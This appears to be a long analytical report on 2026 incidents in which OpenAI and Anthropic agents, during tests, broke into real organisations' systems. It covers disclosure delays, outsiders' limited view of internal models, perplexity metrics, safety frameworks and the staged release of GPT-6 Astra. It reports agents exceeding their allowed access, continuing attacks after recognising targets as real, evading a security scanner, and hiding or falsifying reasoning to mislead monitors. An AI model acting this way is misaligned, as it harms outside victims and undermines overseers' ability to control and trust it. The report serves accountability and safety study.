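OpenAI defined the investigation's scope as 26 June to 13 July, and the researchers worked almost entirely on the period from 7 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives only the narrower dates. The scope excluded the events in training, the later takeover of OpenAI's cluster and the company's response. OpenAI could remove any non-public information and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The researchers say that, except where they note it, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions.

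METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It admits that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. It stands by its findings. The report is good evidence of what the agents did in those few days, but the public has only OpenAI's account of why the earlier warnings had so little effect.

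### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

After reading OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude had broken into the real systems of three outside organisations, in a total of six runs. Anthropic's partner, Irregular, had provided the test environment. Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it had access without either of them knowing.

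Claude's task in each test was to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It obtained login details and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but this did not make it stop.

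Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, where it remained for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans such packages. The package stole login details from that system, and Claude used them to get further into the company's systems. Early on, Claude had noted that this would be a real attack if the internet connection was real, but it then convinced itself otherwise. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

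Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. That fairly describes how they began, because Claude had false information about where it was and used an open connection instead of breaking out of a sandbox. It is a less accurate description of the four runs in which Opus 4.7 had identified its target as real and continued. Anthropic finds it somewhat encouraging that its newest model behaved best, but warns against drawing firm conclusions from three cases that nobody set up as a comparison.

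Anthropic started its review on 23 July and found all three cases by the next day. It contacted the three organisations on 27 July and informed the public on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything, and neither had Anthropic before its review, although the earliest cases dated from April. It says that checking the connections before the tests began and watching the logs as they ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

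The first search also missed a fourth break-in, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff came across it in August while collecting transcripts for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious as these four.

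All four cases arose during evaluation. The internal research model was unreleased, and the early version of Opus 4.6 presumably was too. Anthropic does not say in its accounts whether Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 were already on sale when the tests took place.

### Government testers and government websites

The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem in its own tests of Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions online. The institute reported this itself on 4 August. The case shows that moving dangerous tests from a company to a public body does not make them safe.

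Further cases from Anthropic's review became public in October. They were less serious, but some involved government websites. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes how Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheap model already on public sale, had to carry out example tasks on random web pages. It found a police page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and submitted a tip, dated 18 July, claiming to remember someone who matched the description. The police had treated the tip as spam and spent no time on it. They learned where it came from only when Anthropic contacted them.

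In other tests, Mythos 5 used access tokens it had found to request data from a government property map, and got data from a state agency without paying the required fee. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian news report, adds that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the US State Department's website. The department did not process them. The Trump administration has since told AI companies to notify victims and fix such problems.

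OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had interfered with websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Insider also mentions a crude, unsuccessful attack on the Education Department's website. The evaluator Transluce recorded that attack and presumed that the agents behind it were linked to OpenAI.

Another case, from 18 June, involved the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September.

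### How long outsiders waited

The delays below run from the event itself. Where only the month is known, the table gives the shortest and longest possible delay.

| Case | When it happened | When the company knew | When the victim or government learned of the company's role | When the public learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model posts its results | 11 May or earlier | Unknown, but OpenAI closed the entry quickly | Unknown | 20 July | At least 70 days to the public |
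| OpenAI agents use exposed Hugging Face tokens | 13 and 26 May | Unknown | Unknown | 26 August | 105 and 92 days to the public |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July (Hugging Face reported the attack on 16 July) | 9 days to the victim, 10 to the public |
| Anthropic's first three break-ins | From April | 24 July | 27 July, for the two victims it could reach | 30 July | For the earliest: 88–117 days to the victim, 91–120 to the public |
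| Anthropic's fourth break-in | January | August | Unknown, but by 9 September | 9 September | 221–251 days to the public |
| UK institute's test of Mythos 5 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 4 August | Unknown |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July | Unknown | Unknown | October | At least 75 days to the public |
| OpenAI agents on US federal websites | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September | Unknown |
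| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Unknown | 10 September | Unknown | 84 days to the government |

Once the companies understood that they had caused a break-in, they disclosed it quickly. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later. Anthropic took three days to tell its first victims and six to tell everyone else. Nearly all of the delay came earlier, while the companies did not know what their own agents had done. A reporting deadline that started only when a company discovered an incident would therefore have changed little, since Anthropic would have had to read its logs in April to report much sooner.

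In the case of the long-running model, by contrast, OpenAI noticed the GitHub posting quickly enough to close it but said nothing in public for at least ten weeks. Fixing the problem may explain some of that delay, but not all of it, because OpenAI restored access several weeks before it published its account.

### Did limited use catch the problems early?

OpenAI draws an encouraging lesson from the long-running model. The company argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so it is better to start with a few users, watch closely and stop when something goes wrong. OpenAI did stop in this case. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon, quoted by Transformer, thought it a good sign that the company withdrew a popular tool even though this slowed its own research. The model would probably have caused more trouble if OpenAI had sold it to millions of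 people first.

The argument depends on someone watching and being willing to stop. In the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, the monitoring worked at least twice. Staff looked at what the agents were doing, and OpenAI either let the tests continue or restarted them after repairs. The company slowed down only after the break-in, when it paused some of its training for two weeks, as *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes. At Anthropic, nobody was watching the tests closely enough to see the break-ins.

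"Limited use" also refers to the number of people using a model. Few OpenAI employees used the research model, but the company launched tens of thousands of agents across several models in its July tests.

Outsiders bore the risk without knowing it. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and pay for an investigation, and it advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. The known damage was limited. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and data, and OpenAI says its customers lost nothing. But the agents were trying to pass a test, and with the same access and a different aim, they could have done much more harm.

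On balance, the encouraging interpretation fits the incident with the long-running model and little else. Even that incident fits imperfectly, because contestants had copied the published result before OpenAI could remove it.

Outsiders could see some of these incidents but seldom saw enough to understand them. Hugging Face had its own security logs, the registry's automatic checks removed Claude's malicious package, and the Philadelphia police had a strange message in their spam. Transluce connected an attack with a probable source. From the other signals, outsiders could tell that something had happened but not which company's model had done it or, in the case of the false tip, even that a model was involved. Anthropic's first two victims did not recognise any signal.

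Much of what the public now knows about Anthropic's cases came out through a single chain of events. Hugging Face noticed and reported an attack, which helped OpenAI trace it to its own agents. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records, and preparations for METR's review uncovered the case that the search had missed. OpenAI might have made the connection without Hugging Face's report, since it found the stolen login details in its own investigation. But if OpenAI had not made the connection, Anthropic would have had no obvious reason to start looking in July. No state law seems to have required OpenAI to report the break-in, according to a legal comment quoted in Transformer.

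## What can outsiders find out about a company's internal models?

Anyone who pays for a released model can study it without asking the developer. In spring 2026, Prime Intellect had two public coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, compete for two weeks in the NanoGPT speedrun, the training contest that OpenAI's long-running model also entered. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) covers about 10,000 training runs and describes several problems with the agents' behavior. Claude Code kept stopping to ask for directions despite instructions to carry on, which lost it about 22 hours in its first session. Codex almost never stopped, but it could spend hours adjusting the same few settings. Claude also falsely claimed that Codex had not repeated certain experiments to check them. Prime Intellect published the logs, so other people can check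 its account.

Outsiders produce evidence about released models all the time. Users post odd answers, researchers run benchmarks, rivals compare the models with their own, and journalists follow up complaints. None of them need the developer's permission, and if one gets something wrong, others can repeat the test.

Nearly everyone who sees an internal model's answers works for the company that built it. Outsiders can't test the model and may not know it exists. They depend on what the company publishes, what its staff reveal, what a few invited assessors may report, and any traces the model leaves on other people's systems.

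### What companies publish

Company posts and system cards contain the most detail, and are often the only public source on how a company monitors its models or what its staff use them for. But a system card normally comes out with the model, after the period of internal use. The research prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never meant for release, so it had no launch at which a system card would normally be published.

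Companies also decide where to publish the information. Anthropic put its estimate of its own research speed-up in the system card for Haiku 5.5, so people who wanted to know about the company's internal research had to look in a product's documentation.

Scientific results are unusual because outsiders can check them without access to the model. A correct proof shows that the model that produced it is at least that capable. But outsiders can learn little from a proof about how often the model fails, what else it can do, or how it behaves when it meets an obstacle. Companies also have little reason to announce the problems their models couldn't solve.

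### One unreleased model, from May to July 2026

Before OpenAI had announced anything, the OpenAI model that disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture left its first known public trace, an unauthorised entry (number 287) on the speedrun's GitHub page. On 14 May, Prime Intellect reported that Claude had set a record of 2,930 steps. A footnote OpenAI published in July lists that record among those that credit entry 287, so the entry must have been public by 14 May.

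Prime Intellect's post doesn't suggest that the company knew where the idea came from. It concluded that AI agents struggle to come up with new ideas and need human records to build on, which was a fair judgement of the two public models. But OpenAI's footnote also lists a record of 2,990 steps, which Prime Intellect gives as the human baseline. At least one idea behind the "human" records had apparently come from an AI model that nobody outside OpenAI could use. Although Prime Intellect had studied the public models carefully, its findings didn't show readers what the best models could do.

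The public learned of the model on 20 May, when OpenAI (2026) announced the mathematical result. The problem is to find how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős had conjectured that the number could grow only slightly faster than *n*. The model refuted this by finding arrangements with at least *n* to the power 1 + δ pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014.

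OpenAI published the proof, a shortened version of the model's reasoning, and figures on how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computing power. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper. OpenAI described the model as general-purpose and not trained specifically for mathematics. It did not name the model or say when training had ended, who was using it in-house, or with what permissions. It also did not mention that it had designed the model to work alone for very long periods.

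In June, the public discussion was still about the mathematics. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reports that several mathematicians had received early access to the result, which let them judge the proof but not the model's behaviour. Meanwhile, OpenAI had paused internal use of the model or was about to restore it. The company has not published the dates, but on 20 July it said that access had resumed "several weeks ago", which suggests June or the first days of July. An outsider who had read everything available in June would have known that the model was very good at geometry but would not have known about the pause.

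OpenAI's post of 20 July linked the mathematical result to the model's long-running design, its escape from the sandbox and the pause. Outsiders could check that part of the story because the footnote identified the GitHub entry, but they could not check OpenAI's statement that it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards since restoring access. In the post, OpenAI still did not name the model or say how many people used it or how many times it had misbehaved.

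The model's proof became public two months before its misbehaviour did. OpenAI had asked independent experts to check the proof, but it published only its own account of the misbehaviour.

### Surveys, leaks and outside assessors

Surveys of staff can show how people use a model in their daily work, which benchmarks can't. But staff have to guess what they would have achieved without the model. This was a problem when Anthropic's employees estimated their productivity for METR, because they had not worked without AI for some time. To run a survey, outsiders also need the company's cooperation, or at least a way to reach its staff.

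Leaks can reveal that a model exists before its developer announces it, as happened with Mythos. But leaks are incomplete, and outsiders seldom know what is missing. They can learn little from a leaked name or document about how a company uses the model day to day.

Some employees speak publicly under their own names. Mills quotes a post from September in which Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Readers know who he is and that he was in a position to judge. But he gave no details of the models that led him to this judgement. An employee who disclosed such details would risk losing their job, and perhaps a lawsuit if the law did not protect them.

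Outside assessors can ask their own questions and see internal data. METR assessed internal agents in May 2026, and its later work at OpenAI and Anthropic produced the most detailed independent accounts of what happens inside these companies. Because the companies could remove material from those later reports, outsiders may have to guess what is missing. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin, who suspects that the unredacted report on Anthropic contains a particular measure of its models' progress, though he stresses that he has no inside information. Embedded evaluators with continuing access could follow a model over time, but the public would still depend on what the evaluators were allowed to publish.

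### What insiders told Axios

The broadest account from inside the companies is by Mills, published on 24 November 2026. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the stronger models could be released safely. They also said these models had become difficult, and perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests.

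Companies watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers. The sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version to satisfy the people checking it. If this is true, a company could read the records carefully and still misunderstand what its model was doing.

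Some people at the companies think the problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees also told Axios that they feared executives would put profit before safety. All of these claims come from anonymous sources.

The companies confirmed much less:

- OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.
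- Anthropic's spokesperson said that it might slow down or hold models back even at a cost to itself. The company had already delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for a recent model to allow time for better security.

Neither statement confirms that models had deceived their monitors or that staff could not control the models. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* notes that the investigation names none of the employees and includes no response from executives to the accusation about profits.

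The number of sources makes it unlikely that Mills was reporting the worries of a few disgruntled people. But sources could be familiar with the debate without having seen the test results, and readers can't tell how many had seen them or which claims apply to which company or model. Some evidence on the record broadly supports what the sources said, though not their strongest claim, that some models may be impossible to control. The 2026 incidents had already shown that both companies sometimes failed to contain their models during tests. Two days before the investigation appeared, OpenAI's chief scientist also wrote that he expected the main methods of checking models for misalignment to get worse.

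Some politicians now want to hear from the staff themselves. IBTimes UK quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, as saying Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees". Testimony would let lawmakers ask what each person had seen, which readers of an anonymous account can't do.

### What OpenAI's perplexity figures disclosed

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the essay containing the chief scientist's remark, also published figures on how well OpenAI's models predict text, including one for an unreleased model. Companies normally keep such figures secret. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing them would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but thought that shared safety measures were more urgent. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* found no comparable figures from other developers.

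A language model learns in pretraining to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it has not seen. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that testers look up the probability the model gave to each token that came next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average the results. The average is the log-perplexity, and a lower number means better predictions. A value of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37 per cent for the correct token (*e* to the power −0.99), and a value of 0.76 to about 47 per cent.

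OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training data. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* relates the scores to abilities that OpenAI saw in its models:

| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning |
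| Below 0.8 | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | A model began to answer long-standing open questions in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | Pachocki expects further abilities but does not know which |

Pachocki admits that OpenAI did not know in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and that it may not be testing for the next ones. Even the developer, then, can learn from the measure that a model has improved a great deal without learning what the model can now do.

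The figures also show a sudden acceleration. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the scores of 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. They excluded the unreleased model from this calculation, so it did not create the apparent acceleration. OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

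Outsiders have reasons to be careful with the curve. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects its shape may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits using only a small amount of test data. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the scores may not be adjusted for that. Raschka would like to see the same figures plotted against the computing power used for training. Without that plot, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from larger training runs.

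Perplexity also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Pachocki himself acknowledges, in a list of the metric's weaknesses reproduced in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models far more capable without improving their score. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's chart, although almost three years separate them. Perplexity would also miss the risk from any later training that made a model as persistent as the one that attacked Hugging Face.

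Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross the first limit until they could monitor models better, for instance with a successor to reading the chain of thought. He also wants shared standards for testing such models and challenging their safety cases (the arguments that they are safe enough to use) by the time anyone first uses them, even internally. He considers the proposal urgent because AI could produce a flood of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and he doubts that monitoring will improve as quickly.

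Comparing companies would be difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers Anthropic's score. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90 each. A company that divides the passage into 100 tokens would score 0.90, while one that divides it into 120 would score 0.75 and look much more advanced. Developers could solve this problem by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead, but they would still have to agree on the text. Mowshowitz thinks it would be useful to see how each company's own models improve over time, even if nobody can compare companies.

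### How far ahead are the internal models?

Dates are the most solid evidence of the gap. The table lists cases with a known or approximate date when a model existed inside the company. Most of the figures are minimums, because the model may have existed before the first known date or was still unreleased on the last one.

| Model | Earliest evidence | Last known status | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | In-house six months before release, according to Stix and colleagues | Released in 2023 | About six months |
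| OpenAI's long-running model | GitHub entry by 11 May 2026, according to Transformer | Limited internal use on 20 July | At least 70 days |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | End of training in July 2026 | Unreleased in late October | Nearly three months or more |
| Anthropic's Model 4 | Company-wide use from late September 2026, in Brinton's reading | Unreleased in late October | About a month or more |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | METR tested it for ten business days before release | Released in September 2026 | At least two weeks |

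These gaps are hard to compare because they start at different points. Model 2's starts at the end of training, Model 4's at company-wide use, and Opus 5.5's at an outside test. The table's minimum for Opus 5.5 comes only from METR's description of its own access. System cards could make the gaps comparable for released models by giving the date when staff first used each model for real work. The table also includes only models that outsiders have heard of, so it can't show how long the most secret ones stay in-house.

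The public evidence does not support a precise figure for how much better the internal models are. For Anthropic, the best public estimate is still Brinton's reading of METR's chart, an average lead of about five points on the company's capabilities index. For OpenAI, Mowshowitz sees a further gap on the perplexity chart between GPT-6.2 Astra and the unreleased model. The chart shows that the internal model is better at predicting code, but not how much more it can do. The Axios sources call the internal models "far more powerful" but give no measure. The evidence does make it very likely that both companies have had better models than the public for much of 2026, probably with a lead of a few months.

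The perplexity figures also give a sense of scale to Patel's point that the same delay matters more when models improve faster. At the pace Cotra and Denain found for the period since early 2026, three months of progress lowers OpenAI's log-perplexity by about 0.04, half the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on this measure. At the earlier pace, three months would have lowered it by less than 0.006. Equal steps in perplexity need not mean equal steps in ability, and Pachocki expects smaller improvements in perplexity to bring larger gains in ability as models approach the best possible score. If he is right, outsiders who judge a company by its public models will underestimate its internal ones by more each year.

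## How do companies test a model and widen access in stages?

Outsiders see little of an unreleased model, so the company that built it decides almost alone when staff may use it and when customers may. The large developers have written rules for these decisions, usually called frontier safety policies. Most are based on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists other features they tend to share, such as conditions for halting development and a schedule for tests during training, before deployment and afterwards.

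### Rules for staff and rules for customers

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before deploying a model that reaches High, and must also do so during development if the model reaches Critical, whether or not it plans a release. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

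By November 2026, OpenAI described a stricter practice, under which it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment and another before release to customers. During research, the company relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring because it can't yet be sure how the model will behave. Once staff use the model for practical work, it has wider access, so safety depends more on the model behaving well. OpenAI has not finished turning this practice into policy. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in late September, argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it, but calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star".

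The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force since 24 February 2026 relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. It no longer includes the company's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Google DeepMind extended its Frontier Safety Framework to internal use in September 2025. Once a model reaches certain levels of ability in AI research, the company reviews the safety case before large-scale internal deployment as well as before release.

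Policies don't show what companies do in practice. In a November 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, asked OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese developer Z.ai whether outside safety tests came before or after broad internal deployment. Two companies didn't answer. One answered "before". Another said that the outside tests for cyberattacks, scheming and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it) had come first. The fifth, apparently OpenAI, answered "after".

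The institute also asked how much safety testing the companies required before broad internal use. Again only three answered. One required as much as for a release, and one had no formal requirements. OpenAI cited the rule on Critical models and mentioned nothing for models below that level, which suggests that a High model could be used widely inside the company without the checks a release would need.

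Two companies said they gave staff access to helpful-only models only for a limited time and for a legitimate research purpose. One of these also kept records of all internal use for at least 30 days. None ticked the options for analysing every internal interaction or for live monitoring of suspicious output. These brief answers are self-reported and a year old. OpenAI, at least, now monitors all internal use of its coding agent Codex, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

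OpenAI added in the survey that it had no Critical models and expected to update its framework before it had one. It released its first model treated as High in cybersecurity the following February and had a Critical one about seven months later.

### GPT-6 Astra, from the warning to the release

The public first heard of Astra on 2 August 2026, when OpenAI announced that the unreleased model had solved ten long-standing mathematical problems at a cost of about $2,000 each, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026). Five days later, the company warned that the model might be dangerous.

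OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company concluded "last night", from expert assessments and tests over the previous few days, that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI published no test scores with the warning.

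OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet a stricter security standard, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection of its weights. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company promised to slow Astra's development until the safeguards were ready, as its framework required. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

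Astra was already solving research problems before the tests that led to these restrictions. On 7 August, OpenAI also began to require monitoring whenever Astra used tools. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had previously required this monitoring only in training and evaluation. The framework calls for extra protection during development, but a company can only apply it once tests have shown what the model can do.

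In the August post, OpenAI also described several pauses. Right after the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let the work resume project by project. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, including some of Astra's training. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. Some training and testing of Astra continued under the new rules, so OpenAI never stopped all work on the model.

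The new monitoring uses small detectors to inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, the company expects staff to stop the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent could therefore carry on for about an hour before anyone intervened. The monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers, which gives a company a reason to cut back on it.

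On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed its finding, and *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests run by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer running it. It also found a way to get from an ordinary user account to full control of an operating system.

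In the same post, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, based partly on how the model behaved in tests. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also added tempting ways to cheat to the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test in the Hugging Face incident, to see whether models would take them. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the surrounding security systems in 56 per cent of these tests, while Astra never did.

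There is stronger evidence of what Astra can do than of how it will behave. A working attack proves that the model can produce one, but good behaviour in a simulation doesn't prove that it will behave well elsewhere. OpenAI had designed the trap after an incident it knew about, and had meanwhile trained Astra to respect security restrictions. The UK's AI Security Institute later reported considerably worse behaviour in its own simulations, for which it had switched off OpenAI's cyber filters.

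OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, starting with organisations in its Daybreak Access programme. Paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A stage that lasts only days gives a company little time to notice slow or rare failures before millions of people have the model, so the evidence about its safety in ordinary use still came almost entirely from before the launch. OpenAI widened access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities more slowly, limiting them to a small group of testers and planning to offer them later to more people who defend computer systems.

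| Decision | Evidence that OpenAI cited | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Treat Astra as possibly Critical and pause some internal work | Unpublished test results and expert assessments | 7 August, the day after OpenAI reached its conclusion |
| Pause some training for two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in | 18 August |
| Restart the largest training run on 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place | 1 September |
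| Rate Astra Critical but fit for release | Cyber tests, expert attacks, and tests of refusals and cheating | 1 September, in summary |
| Begin the rollout | The same evidence, with more detail in the system card | 3 September |

OpenAI made all these decisions itself. Its framework divides the work among the advisory group, the leadership and the board's committee, but in the announcements of August and 1 September the company wrote only "we" and did not say what any of them had recommended or approved. Outsiders could not tell whether anyone had objected, and they learned of the restart four days after it happened.

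### What use can reveal that tests miss

OpenAI's best argument for letting staff use a model before outsiders do is its experience with the long-running model that it withdrew and later restored. Its existing tests had missed the problem behaviour because, OpenAI says, they suited models that worked for a shorter time and gave up more easily. To get past a security scanner, for example, the model split a login token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them as the program ran.

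OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, covering situations it would not have known to test without real use. OpenAI says that when a model improved on these tests, it also behaved more safely in real use. The company found that its models forgot instructions during long tasks, so it trained them to remember better. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it so that the user can review what the model has done and decide whether to continue.

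Later research at the company, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026), supports the point that models can behave differently in tests and in real use. The models it describes respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. This is surprising because the models often think about what a test is looking for, and might be expected to behave better when they suspect one. Models with better test results still tended to do better in practice, so a company can use tests to compare two models even when it can't rely on them to predict how often either will misbehave.

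OpenAI's evidence that it had fixed the long-running model is weaker. Replaying earlier misbehaviour gives only a rough check of whether the new safeguards catch known failures, because the model doesn't always try the same thing again. The replay can't show what the model will do in a new situation, and the original tests had the same weakness. Restoring access on a small scale reduces the risk of new failures only if the company limits what the model can reach as well as how many people use it.

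The argument also supports internal use only as a stage in testing, with enough time for problems to appear before the company widens access. If a company gives its whole staff a model on the day training ends, it discovers the model's failures while already exposed to them. Staff also use models differently from customers, so months of trouble-free programming at an AI company are weak evidence of how a model will handle, for instance, a hospital's records.

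### A company that judges its own tests

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51 per cent, so companies could have made up much of the shortfall without new scientific advances.

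The scores are partly a matter of judgement, and low scores are natural in a young field, so the details matter more. Many policies use phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development, and leave it unclear who makes the final decision. Outsiders therefore can't predict what the company will do or check afterwards whether it kept its promise. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving an internal audit, and only Anthropic documented anything like a senior executive in charge of risk.

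OpenAI still does not specify when a review is compulsory. In its November post, it said only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. The staff behind the decisions can also change. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July, the month of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains.

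A company can also change the policy itself. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker over time without a clear justification. Anthropic's February 2026 change is the most important example, because the company gave up the promise that would have set it back most. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The serious argument for this change is that if only the more careful company stops, the others carry on, and the public may end up depending on whichever company cared least about safety. But every company can make the same argument about its rivals. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that companies which measure their risk against one another could lower their standards together.

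Anthropic did slow down after making the change. In its August post on alignment and security improvements, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. This was in addition to the pretraining delay that its spokesperson described to Axios. The company sometimes did more in 2026 than its policy promised. Outsiders would have had little basis for complaint if it had done less, because that would not have broken the policy.

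Outsiders have begun to scrutinize these decisions, but mostly after the fact. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control in 80 incidents. The assessors now working inside the company will see some unreleased models, but critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) consider their access very narrow.

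### The model that OpenAI did not release

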